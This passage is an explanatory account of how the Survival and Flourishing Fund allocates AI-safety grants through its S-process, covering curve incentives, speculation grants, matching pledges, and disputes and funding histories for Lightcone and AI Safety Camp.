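The straight line rewards applicants who say they could use a lot of money, because the grant rises in proportion to the amount they can plausibly claim to need. Suppose a recommender stops funding an applicant once the next dollar is worth less than h, because the money has better uses elsewhere. The applicant then gets L × (1 − h/a). If a = 10 and h = 5, an applicant that could use $200,000 gets $100,000, and one that could use $400,000 gets $200,000.

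Mowshowitz described the problem this creates for a recommender who wants to give an organisation the $200,000 it needs and no more. If the recommender enters $200,000 as the point where more money stops being useful, the organisation will get less. The recommender can bend the curve sharply outwards, which Mowshowitz considered a hack and a little dishonest, or accept a story about what the organisation would do with $400,000, such as skip next year's fundraising. He advised applicants to ask for a lot if they could make a credible case for spending it, though an applicant that asks for less is more likely to get its full request.

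The designers planned to let recommenders draw any curve that never rises. A recommender could then draw one that stays flat up to $200,000 and drops steeply after that. This would fix the problem with the formula, but people would still tend to start from whatever figure the applicant named.

Allowing only falling curves causes another problem. If a laboratory needs $100,000 to hire an engineer, each additional dollar may be worth little until the total gets close to that amount. A program that allocates $1,000 at a time would then never give the laboratory its first $1,000. The recommender therefore has to overstate the value of the early dollars, and the program may then stop halfway to the salary, though the funder can still correct the amount by hand.

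### No veto over a harmful project

A recommender gives a project nothing whether they think it is mediocre or think it might cause a disaster. Even if A believed that Z was dangerous, Z would still get $150,000 from B. Effective altruists call this the unilateralist's curse, in which several people can each act alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everyone and may be mistaken.

Mowshowitz's group unanimously gave up the veto that had let recommenders keep a grant off the published list. He would have felt obliged to veto at least one organisation, and people might have taken his not vetoing a grant as approval. Without vetoes, the fund could publish the whole list without implying that any recommender endorsed all of it. In an extreme case, a recommender could still issue some kind of ultimatum. Mowshowitz thought someone would have done so if one particular organisation had been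 about to get money, but he wasn't sure it would have worked.

The fund then let recommenders publicly disown grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* already uses an asterisk to mark some grants as controversial. No grant had an asterisk in the second half of 2023, and two had them in 2025. The asterisk protects the recommenders' reputations and warns other donors, but the applicant still gets the money.

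Mowshowitz wanted recommenders to be able to enter negative numbers that the others could see and consider as they chose. Subtracting these numbers automatically would be riskier. In the first example, B has no interest in Y but likes X. If B could cancel Y's grant by declaring Y harmful, A's remaining $44,000 would move to X, so B would have a reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz said that every mathematical fix he had thought of created similar bad incentives.

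The designers chose to risk funding some bad projects so that they wouldn't miss unusual good ones. This is reasonable for most research and community projects, where the worst likely result is wasted money. It is much harder to defend in a field such as biosecurity, where a mistake could hurt people outside the project. The funder can refuse a biosecurity grant, but only if an objector gets the funder's attention, because the numbers don't record objections.

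### The average as an extra recommender

When recommenders take turns allocating money, an organisation that all of them like but none ranks first can miss out. In 2024 the fund added a synthetic mean recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of the other recommenders' and whose budget is allocated through the same process. Three organisations got their whole recommendation from it that year, and the largest was $97,000 for The Future Society.

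The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how differently the two methods can treat applicants. FAR AI, a research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the mean recommender. MIRI got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from one panel of three people and nothing from the mean recommender. Either MIRI's average score was low, or it already had so much money that the average value of another dollar was small.

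With averaging, the scale of each evaluator's numbers matters again. In the first example, if B multiplied both numbers by ten, the averaged evaluator would give X $138,000, Z $162,000 and Y nothing, although B's preferences hadn't changed. By 2025 the fund weighted the average to give each recommender equal influence, which should prevent this.

The mean recommender also does little to prevent grants to projects that some people think are harmful. In 2025 two recommenders disowned a grant to the company Ovelle Bio, but the mean recommender still allocated it $108,000. If zero was the lowest possible mark, a strong objection lowered the average no more than indifference would have.

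### Separate tracks and specialists

The 2024 round also split the recommenders into three tracks. Six worked on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track, which covered AI and the concentration of power, and three on the Fairness Track, which covered AI that helps disadvantaged people. An applicant's total was the sum of the amounts from the three tracks and the mean recommender. This let Tallinn get more opinions on two subjects without setting up separate application processes.

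In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $14 million, though the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The Fairness Track's recommenders directed $1.8 million, less than expected. Applications flagged for freedom received $11.8 million in total from all recommenders, so at least $2.2 million of the Freedom Track's money went to projects that hadn't asked the track to consider them. When the software lets any recommender fund any applicant, the funder's view of each recommender's judgment matters more than the name of the track.

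For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The new rounds have their own recommenders and applicants, so money can't move between subjects in the same way.

Habryka would let recommenders specialise more. He complained to Chen that the fund wanted every recommender to read every application, and thought people should be free to skip subjects they know nothing about. Turn-taking suits this well, because a recommender who leaves an application blank doesn't stop anyone else from funding it. Averaging works badly because, if the program treated blanks as zeros, an application that only one expert had read would look as though everyone else had rejected it.

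In the 2025 round, the algorithm also raised the scores of applicants willing to take some of their money as a matching pledge, a promise that Tallinn will pay if other donors give too. The increase was meant to reflect the outside money. If a pledge of $100,000 draws in $100,000 from others, each of Tallinn's dollars appears to do twice as much. The increase is too large if those donors would have given anyway, or would otherwise have given to a similar charity.

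### An AI recommender

Habryka told Chen that an AI recommender had taken part in every round. He didn't think a recommender had to be a person, and was also open to teams. The announcements for 2024 and 2025 divide all the recommended money among the three tracks and the mean recommender, so the AI apparently didn't direct a budget in those years. The method would make it easy to give an AI a budget, because it would enter the same curves as everyone else and a funder could see what it would do with a million dollars before deciding whether to trust it with any. An AI could also read every application, though applicants might learn to tailor their writing to it.

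## The Survival and Flourishing Fund in operation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects and evaluates applications while donors keep their money until the end of each round. Its recommendations grew from under $2 million in the first half of 2020 to more than $63 million in the 2026 Main Round. The table compares the fund's estimate before each round with the result, in millions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its report on the 2025 round, and the 2026 figures come from its home page.

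| Round | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, first half | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 |
| 2020, second half | 2.5–3 | 3.63 |
| 2021, first half | 9–10 | 9.76 |
| 2021, second half | 8–12 | 9.61 |
| 2022, first half | 5–10 | 8.06 |
| 2022, second half | 8 | 10 |
| 2023, first half | 10 | 21 |
| 2023, second half | 9–21 | 21.29 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 |
| 2026 Main Round | 14–28 | 63.64 |

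These rounds add up to about $204 million, nearly a third of it from 2026. The 2025 recommendations came to about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence. Eight of the eleven rounds exceeded the top of the published estimate. Some of the recent money depends on recipients raising matching donations, so the sums paid may be lower.

Jaan Tallinn was the main funder for most of this period. The fund's own account also contributed in 2020, Jed McCaleb joined in 2021, and the Future of Life Institute joined in late 2023. When the fund opened the 2026 round, it named Tallinn as the only funder, but Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, had joined by the end. In the published list of grants, Moskovitz's share is about $29 million, and Tallinn's is about $25 million outright plus $9 million in matching pledges. Tallinn's share alone would have exceeded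 the estimate.

### Who received the money

Six recommenders directed the $9.6 million in the second half of 2021. The next table covers the three latest rounds, with amounts in millions of dollars, including pledges.

| Round | Recommenders | Largest recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund 1.62; Center for AI Safety 1.15; Centre for Long-Term Resilience 1.08; MATS 0.64; Palisade Research 0.59 |
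| 2025 | 12 | AI Futures Project 2.04; AI Policy Institute 1.64; MIRI 1.61; SecureDNA 1.50; Lightcone Infrastructure 1.31 |
| 2026 | 12 planned | Lightcone Infrastructure 3.68; Oath Technologies 2.98; Atlas Computing 2.78; METR 2.20; Effective Institutions Project 2.19 |

The 80 recipients on the 2024 list received an average of about $240,000 each. Many of the largest work on AI policy or on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, as Palisade and METR do. Another of the largest, SecureDNA, screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. An outside count, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, put AI's share of the 2025 money at 86 per cent, or about $29 million, and biosecurity's at about $2.5 million. The rest went to causes including fertility, longevity and mathematics.

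The fund's favourites have changed. CFAR, which received $1 million from BERI's early grant programme, got $5,000 in 2026.

Tallinn and Moskovitz often gave very different amounts to the same recipient. Moskovitz gave the research group Dovetail $1 million and Tallinn gave it $19,000, while Tallinn gave Oath $2.73 million and Moskovitz gave it $243,000. These gaps don't necessarily reflect disagreement. In the S-process, money from one funder lowers the value of the next dollar, so the other may have found the need mostly covered.

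The fund also gives money outside its general rounds. Since 2024 an Initiative Committee has made grants without taking applications. In a special round in 2024, the fund recommended $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", features built into AI chips that could enforce rules on how people use the chips. In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the software, offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect each other's security before they release new models.

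### Tracks and theme rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track, for AI that helps disadvantaged people, seems to have reached applicants outside the fund's usual circle. Nine recipients on the fund's 2024 list had no speculation grant, the early payment that normally gets an application into a round. Eight of them, including university groups at Brown and Berkeley, received a total of about $1.87 million from the Fairness Track, or 83 per cent of everything it recommended.

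Having several panels can also help with conflicts of interest. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. MIRI received only $46,000 through the Main Track and nearly all of its SFF money through the Freedom Track. If all the recommenders with a high opinion of MIRI had worked there, it would have received very little.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that each of its 2026 theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, would distribute $2 million to $4 million. It expected to announce the results by the end of November 2026.

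The fund chose these themes partly because of AI. It argues that how people treat animals now may influence the values built into AI systems, and that more intelligent humans would have a better chance of keeping pace with AI. On climate, it concedes that AI's effect on the environment is currently tiny, and it chose carbon emissions partly because they are easy to measure. Applicants don't need any connection to AI, so these rounds could make the fund less concentrated on a single field, though their combined budget is small compared with the Main Round's.

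### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months from start to finish, which is too long for a new project that needs to pay rent. *Speculation grants* are meant to fill this gap. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers gives a trusted person, known as a speculator, a budget to spend on applications without waiting for the recommenders. It works like this:

1. An applicant fills in the fund's general form, which automatically counts as a request for a speculation grant.
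2. Any speculator can approve the request, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.
3. The recommenders later evaluate the same application in the next round.
4. If they recommend more than the speculation grant, the applicant gets the difference. If they recommend less, the applicant keeps the speculation grant and gets nothing more.
5. The fund settles the grant by adding money to the speculator's budget.

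The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* called the last step "impact futures". It reported about 20 volunteer speculators with a combined budget of about $10 million, up from an initial $4 million. Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka designed the system to give larger budgets to speculators whose early bets look good in hindsight.

A speculator's reward depends on what the next recommenders think of an application some months later, usually before anyone knows whether the project succeeded. Speculators who want larger budgets therefore have a reason to guess what the recommenders will like. This is useful if the recommenders have good judgment, but it discourages speculators from backing good projects that the recommenders are likely to misunderstand.

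Speculators don't always follow this incentive, or don't always guess well. In 2024 they gave $480,000 to the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, which kept the full amount although the recommenders would have given it $32,000. Speculation grants exceeded the eventual recommendations by a total of $850,000 that year and $590,000 in 2025. Those amounts are modest in rounds of $20 million and $35 million, and the recommenders may have been wrong in some of these cases.

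Speculation grants later became the usual way for an application to enter a round. An application is guaranteed consideration only if it receives one within two weeks of the deadline. A recommender can add an application without one, but according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

Many speculation grants now seem intended to get applications reviewed rather than to meet urgent needs. In 2024, 21 recipients had a speculation grant of exactly $10,000. One was Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and went on to receive a recommendation of $522,000. Longview is unlikely to have needed $10,000 urgently. Tying review to these grants spares recommenders from reading every application, and an applicant has to convince only one speculator. But a few people, some of them anonymous, decide which applications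 the recommenders must look at, and applicants whom none of them know probably find it harder to get reviewed.

### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to take some or all of their money as matching pledges, which have an agreed rate and an upper limit. If Tallinn pledges up to $200,000 at two to one, the recipient has to raise $100,000 elsewhere to collect the full amount.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund wants its recipients to depend less on Tallinn, which is sensible given how much of the field he funds. In 2025 it recommended about $9.7 million as pledges, or 28 per cent of the total. MIRI's award was $1.39 million in pledges and only $215,000 outright. In 2026 METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, received $775,000 outright and a pledge of $1.43 million.

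Pledges are easier for well-known organisations to use. MIRI can run a public fundraiser, but a small research group with no public profile may never find the other donors. A recommender in 2026 complained that the organisers explained the details only at the end of the process, and suspected that several colleagues had left the settings at their defaults. If so, some pledges reflect the software's defaults more than anyone's judgment of what the recipient could raise.

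### When money was plentiful

In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* (2021), Zvi Mowshowitz described a round with more money than good projects that evaluators could identify. Evaluation was therefore close to pass or fail, and the size of a successful applicant's grant depended largely on how much it could plausibly ask for.

The S-process rewards large requests most when money is plentiful. Suppose a strong project and a weaker one could each use up to $200,000, and a recommender values the first dollar at 10 for the strong project and 5 for the weaker one. If the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, the size of the grants depends on what the money could do elsewhere.

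| Project | Other uses are worth 1 (money is plentiful) | Other uses are worth 4 (money is scarce) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Weaker | $160,000 | $40,000 |

When money is plentiful, the strong project gets only 12.5 per cent more than the weaker one. The weaker project could easily close the gap by asking for more, since a credible request for $225,000 would bring it the same $180,000. When money is scarce, the strong project gets three times as much as the weaker one, and exaggerating a request helps less.

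Under a pass-or-fail test, applicants benefit from resembling what the recommenders already approve of. Mowshowitz noted that most of the 2021 money went to organisations that explicitly identified with effective altruism. Those organisations may have been the best available, but they also knew how to describe their work in terms familiar to the recommenders.

Mowshowitz wrote a long guide to charities for other donors after the 2024 round, and another in 2025. The fund also began to publish its own lists of grants that more money would pay for, such as *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). In 2026, his fourth round, Mowshowitz thought the opportunities were much better and would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more than he expected the round to have. Some of that additional money later came from Moskovitz.

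Recommenders' judgments matter more when money is scarce, because small differences in the numbers they assign lead to large differences in the grants. But recommenders had less time for each application in 2026, when the round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025.

### Complaints from inside the 2026 round

One of the six Main Track recommenders, whom commenters called Zach, published *SFF is very suboptimal* during the 2026 round. He liked the idea behind the S-process but criticized how the fund ran it. He thought the fund did much more good than harm, and guessed that its grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

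The fund told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. One task gave them an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score each from 0 to 4, or about 20 seconds per application. The applications were so long that Zach doesn't think he read any in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. He also thought some colleagues had entered curves that misrepresented their own views. One smart and experienced recommender at first indicated that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, but changed this after Zach objected. A recommender who thought he might be the person in question said the figure was more sensible in context, but endorsed the rest of Zach's post.

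Zach was also bothered that applicants waited five months from the deadline to a decision. Nobody was responsible for following an organisation from one year to the next, and recommenders didn't always know what other large funders were planning, so they could fund something that Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) would have funded anyway.

Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, replied in the comments. He corrected several claims:

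- Recommenders had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50, and they could divide up the deeper investigations.
- A bug that made the skimming task impossible to finish affected three proposals, and the engineers fixed it within a day of hearing about it.
- The software records every edit. The log showed one case in which Zach's notes had gone back to an earlier version and three in which the software had cut them short, and Ashkie offered to help him restore them.
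- The question about why an applicant needs money quickly is optional and is part of the main form.

He admitted that the software didn't consistently meet a high standard and promised to interview recommenders after the round. He defended the long application because a shorter one would attract more careless submissions, which would compete with the careful ones for attention. His corrections were specific, and the edit log is more reliable than memory. But he didn't address whether the curves reflected what recommenders believed, which matters more for the grants than lost notes do.

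Applicants disagreed about the application form. Austin Chen, who applied and whose charity sponsored other applicants, called it the most complicated application process he had ever seen. A researcher used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can run to over 100 pages, found it a lot easier but thought it had too many near-duplicate questions. People from outside effective altruism may therefore mind the form less than the fund's usual applicants, who can often get money from smaller funds by writing a few paragraphs.

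Mowshowitz thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid but still had a positive view of the fund. He had better software than in earlier rounds and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt short of time. He wrote that no one could keep more than 200 applications in their head at once and that the process was clearly breaking down.

The fund's efficiency depends on this strain. If twelve recommenders had each spent 30 hours, they would have directed about $177,000 per hour of work, more than the illustrative rate for a single $2 million grant at Open Philanthropy. If they had spent three times as long, as Mowshowitz sometimes has, they would have directed about $59,000 per hour. Either way, paying each recommender for a few more hours would cost very little compared with the grants.

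### The dispute over advocacy groups

In 2026 there was a dispute over who could receive speculation grants. In a conversation Chen published as *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka said the fund had suddenly blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations. He said about 25 organisations had in effect been expecting the money, and he knew of one grant worth $500,000. He guessed that the fund had delayed between $3 million and $10 million in total. Small campaigning groups relied on speculation grants because the main round is slow.

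Habryka, who was about to launch a rival to the fund, objected to a second rule. He said the fund would permanently bar anyone who did anything that looked remotely like advocating violence, even telling a joke in which a fictional character advocates it. He expected people to use such a rule to attack their opponents, and other applicants to censor themselves. He blamed the fund's small board, which he listed as Critch, Ashkie and Eric Rogstad, for being risk-averse and having too many opinions about which grants to allow. Chen warned that an AI had edited the transcript and sometimes distorted what the speakers meant, so the rule's exact wording may differ.

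Zach described the policies more mildly, as recent and confusing rules on who could apply, some of which aimed to keep a large fraction of "advocacy" projects from getting money. He thought they wasted evaluators' time, caused uncertainty and risked missing good grants. Another recommender wrote that the fund had asked him to wait until it settled a final policy in September before writing about his biggest concern, which he didn't name.

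The fund's published rules for 2026 are more favorable to advocacy than Habryka's account might suggest. The fund invites applications for "policy advocacy" in the climate round and "legislative advocacy" in the animal welfare round. Under the rules, speculators are supposed to weigh the fund's mission and Tallinn's priorities as well as their own reasons, and an applicant has no right to a grant until a speculator approves it. A group without a speculation grant could still get into the main round if a recommender added its application.

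The fund also had practical reasons to be careful. Individual volunteers, called speculators, had approved more than $8 million in April and May, according to Ashkie, before any panel had discussed the grants. American charities may campaign on public issues, but the law limits their lobbying and forbids them to support candidates. One badly chosen grant could harm Tallinn and every other recipient. A rule against funding people who advocate violence is easy to defend, and most foundations would probably want one. By the autumn Ashkie had published a fund update "in a chaotic world" that covered how his company relates to risk and autonomy.

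It would have been fairer to announce the restriction before the round opened. Groups that had already planned around the money faced a funding gap they couldn't have foreseen. A permanent ban for a joke would also be out of proportion, if Habryka described it accurately. But the fund didn't shut campaigners out of the main round. In the autumn it recommended $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, about two-thirds of it from Tallinn.

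Three other advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the AI Policy Institute and the youth-led campaign Encode, received recommendations worth about $2.9 million in total in 2025 and none in 2026. They may not have applied, or the recommenders may have preferred others, so this is only weak evidence that the new policy hurt them. Habryka's criticism doesn't seem to have hurt his own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which received the largest recommendation of the round.

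### Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

Habryka had already tried to improve on the fund with Lightspeed Grants, which he organised alongside the fund's second round of 2023. Its main aim was to give applicants a good experience. It recommended $9.62 million, 45 per cent of the combined total that the fund announced. Speculators had already paid for some of these grants.

In July 2026 he launched Lightcone Commons for rich donors who don't know whom to trust with their money. He expected many new donors soon, including employees of AI companies who were about to be able to sell their shares. The platform uses the S-process but changes much of what recommenders and applicants had complained about:

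- Anyone giving at least $100,000 in the year can join as a funder, follow any mixture of evaluators, bring their own or pay for a project directly.
- Companies and individuals can apply as well as charities. The form has four questions, and applicants can edit their answers at any time.
- Evaluators can ignore subjects they know nothing about.
- Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that goes through them, and the platform takes another 3 per cent.

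Habryka told Chen he would be happy with about $10 million in the first round and wanted to hold rounds every quarter. By the launch, he expected about $20 million. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, recommendations were due around 23 October, and a second round was due to finish in January 2027.

The fee pays evaluators to be thorough, since someone who directs $2 million would earn $40,000 and has less reason to stop at 30 hours. The fee also gives evaluators a financial interest in being the one rich donors like best, and a donor who knows little about AI safety may struggle to tell good judgment from confidence. Donors can compare evaluators' reasoning before committing money, which should help if they take the time to read it.

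Lightcone Commons also creates a conflict of interest, because Lightcone Infrastructure depends on donations and now advises donors on where to give. BERI had the same kind of conflict until 2019, when it handed its grantmaking to a separate organisation. Evaluators with a conflict can recuse themselves, but Lightcone Infrastructure still chooses many of the evaluators and meets the donors.

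## LessWrong 2.0, AI Safety Camp and other community infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure, which now helps rich donors decide where to give, has depended on donors since Oliver Habryka began rebuilding the discussion site LessWrong in 2017. LessWrong is part of what is called community infrastructure, the forums, training camps and venues that other people use to do their work, and such projects are awkward to fund.

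Donors can usually read the work of a researcher they fund, but it is harder to tell what a grant to a forum produced, because unpaid users write the posts and some would have written the same thing on a blog. Forums also help many people who would never pay for them, since they can read the site for free. About 4.2 million people visited LessWrong in 2025, and fifty cents from each would have covered the roughly $2 million that Lightcone needed from donors for the following year. Habryka has estimated that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, while the site costs more than $1 million.

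LessWrong also needs funding every year, because programmers have to maintain the site and moderators have to read submissions. In 2025 the volume of new material more than tripled, and much of it was AI-generated text that broke the site's rules. A training camp costs less, but its organisers also need salaries every year, and a funder may wait several years to learn whether any participants became researchers.

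### Who has paid for LessWrong

In 2017, people learned about AI alignment mostly by talking to a few researchers. Habryka's team built a companion site, the AI Alignment Forum, so that newcomers could read the main arguments instead. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

BERI paid for some of the early work with one of its grants to CFAR. These are the payments and recommendations with a known amount:

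| When | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | BERI | $100,000 |
| Third quarter of 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $260,000 |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $513,500 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,311,000, including a $500,000 matching pledge |
| Late 2025 to June 2026 | Readers and other donors, through one donation site | $1,457,155 |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.68 million |

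Open Philanthropy also made several grants, according to Eli Rose, who worked on them. It had stopped by late 2024 because Good Ventures, its main funder, had decided to leave this area of work. Open Philanthropy did not decide whether Lightcone still deserved support, but Rose himself thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety.

By then Lightcone ran much more than a website. Its most expensive project is Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley that it rents out for conferences. In 2025 Lighthaven cost $3.6 million, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million. LessWrong and the other projects cost another $1.7 million, and Lightcone also paid $1 million of interest deferred from 2024. Donors covered the gap of about $3.1 million.

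Lightcone can't collect everything that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends for it. Jaan Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp provided $1.7 million to help Lightcone settle with FTX's bankruptcy estate. In return, Tallinn expected to pay only half of any later recommendation until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million. Habryka reports that about half of the fund's recommenders have had to recuse themselves from evaluating Lightcone, often because they are friends with its staff.

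In late 2025 Lightcone had less than a month's money left and appealed to its readers for donations. Habryka warned that it would probably close and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows that donors had given $1,457,155 towards a $2 million goal by June 2026, barely above that minimum, although some people gave by other routes. The $3.68 million recommendation that autumn brought much more relief.

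For most of this period, Habryka also evaluated grants, as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and, in late 2019, as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). LessWrong received no grant in the SFF round he judged, but its host, CFAR, did. In 2025 the ARM Fund became a Lightcone project. People who needed grants may have found it awkward to criticise an organisation whose head helped award them.

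### How much good did the site do?

The best evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, which in 2020 and 2023 surveyed people it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks about what had helped them get there. About 200 people answered the first survey. Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how valuable it thought each person's work was, then divided each organisation's spending by its share of the credit. LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, against $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Only the SPARC summer programme, where volunteers did most of the work, cost less, at $9.

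About 350 people answered a survey in 2023, each picking the four influences that had mattered most to them. LessWrong got about 40 mentions, not counting Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, and Lightcone's other work got 15. 80,000 Hours got 125 on a budget more than twice Lightcone's. Habryka divided the mentions by spending and found Lightcone slightly ahead, but he called this calculation an abuse of the numbers.

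Rose pointed out that Open Philanthropy surveyed people who had gone into the field, so it heard little from anyone LessWrong had put off or misled. The surveys also give little evidence of what extra money would achieve, because most of the writing would continue with a smaller staff. Rose guessed that the returns to extra money fall off three to ten times more steeply for LessWrong than for many other grantees, though he said he had more or less made the number up. The case for keeping the site running is therefore much stronger than the case for expanding it.

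Some of Lightcone's supporters made a similar distinction. One called LessWrong a clear success but suspected that new features might make it worse, and became more optimistic after Habryka replied. Another wanted to fund only Lighthaven, arguing that LessWrong draws writers away from their own blogs and that its voting system encourages groupthink. If LessWrong does draw writers away, some of the traffic growth that Lightcone reports could have come at the expense of those blogs.

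Lighthaven's value is easier to measure, because its users pay. Lightcone asked organisations it already knew for the most they would pay, worked out what the event would cost to host, and charged the midpoint. If an event cost $40,000 to host and its organisers would pay up to $80,000, Lightcone would charge $60,000. On average, the most organisers said they would pay was about twice the cost of hosting. This is encouraging, because they had a reason to understate the figure. But many of them also spend donors' money, so the amount they would pay partly reflects how generous their funders are.

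### How AI Safety Camp works

AI Safety Camp gives newcomers a research project and a team to work on it with. The first camp was in 2018. The early ones met in person, one of them in a Spanish hotel, but the pandemic forced the organisers to move the fourth online, and they stayed there. The recent camps work like this:

1. Anyone can apply to lead a project by writing a plan for it. The organisers help to improve the plan and ask how the work could reduce the risk from AI. For the ninth camp they turned down about a fifth of the proposals for research and a third of those for restricting AI development.
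2. Newcomers apply to join particular projects. The project leaders interview them and choose their own teams.
3. Each team works remotely and part-time for about three months. The leader does research with the team instead of only advising it.
4. The teams write up what they did, and some apply for grants to continue.

The organisers introduced this format partly because famous mentors are scarce. It also let the camp grow from 32 team members in the fourth edition to 130 in the ninth. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, thought the more selective MATS was excellent but could never take everyone worth training. She noted that some people attend the camp first and MATS later.

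AI Safety Camp is cheap to run. In its plan for the tenth edition, it estimated that a minimal version would cost $58,000, which would pay two organisers for four months. A fuller version would cost $313,000, or about $2,000 per person with 160 people. That would cover three organisers for six months and stipends of $1,500 for each project leader and $1,000 for each team member.

### The camp's search for money

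The Long-Term Future Fund gave AI Safety Camp $25,000 in April 2019 and about $29,000 that November. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, thought the camps around this time were the weakest, because he was burned out at one and the pandemic disrupted the next. In 2021, according to Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the camp received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $35,000 from Survival and Flourishing Projects. Ellen said he was often confused about why the camp received a large grant in some years and very little in others.

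AI Safety Camp had received grants that came from FTX money, and after FTX collapsed in November 2022 it froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate asked for it back. In mid-2023 it also froze a year's salary for three staff. One of them left, and Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth camp as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only for participants' stipends.

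The camp's organisers struggled to replace the FTX money. An evaluator for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund was too busy to look closely, and guessed that he wasn't very interested in most of the projects. In early 2023, Open Philanthropy had declined a short request for replacement funding. Ellen thought the camp didn't fit Open Philanthropy's programmes, which favoured university courses and people the funder considered highly promising. He also admitted that his public attacks on Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies couldn't have helped, and that the organisers had spent little time explaining themselves to funders.

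Small donors kept AI Safety Camp going. It raised $65,500 for its tenth edition on Manifund, a site where people can donate to individual projects, but only after Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks. The camp says it also received $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in speculation grants. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not include it in its 2024 recommendations. One speculator said they were a big believer in the camp, and the only other feedback was that the fund had about 100 applications and that money had become tighter.

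The next year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the camp, of which $110,000 was a matching pledge. All of it came from the Freedom Track, and no Main Track recommender chose to fund the camp. In early 2026, Ellen asked for between $20,000 and $90,000 for a twelfth edition on the fundraising page *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, and offered donors a dollar-for-dollar match from the pledge until the end of March. The page had received no donations as of 24 January. Basic running costs would be up to $126,000.

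### Does the camp produce researchers?

AI Safety Camp's organisers say former participants have gone on to take 43 jobs in AI safety and found 10 organisations. Two of the founders of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, attended the camp. The organisers now consider jobs at OpenAI harmful, so they would discount some of those jobs.

In 2023 they commissioned a study to check whether the camp deserved the credit. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* surveyed former participants and got replies from 24, about 10 per cent of them. Four said the camp had been pivotal in their move into alignment research. Arb also looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before, excluding work that came directly from their camp project. Removing those with earlier research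 experience in related fields left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

From a survey of participants, Arb estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of people who attended AI Safety Camp became researchers and wouldn't have done so otherwise. At that rate, a camp of 100 people would produce five to ten researchers. The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000, so Arb gave a middle range of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. This assumes that a cheap camp converts 5 per cent of participants and an expensive one 10 per cent, though Arb had no evidence that a bigger budget improves the rate. If none of the people who ignored the survey had changed careers, the rate would be 1.6 per cent and the cost per researcher between $37,500 and about $190,000.

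Arb compared its figure with the Long-Term Future Fund's study grants, which cost about $53,000 for a year. The comparison favours the camp, but many people need both, since the camp may inspire someone to apply for a study grant. Arb accepted that training more researchers makes less sense if the field lacks money to employ them. It didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research.

The study also had a conflict of interest. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed on the EA Forum that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the organisers could comment on the report before Arb published it. One reader thought that people rarely criticise a client in public, whatever their intentions. The organisers could also cite a survey they hadn't commissioned, by Daniel Filan, in which respondents gave the camp the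 highest average rating for usefulness.

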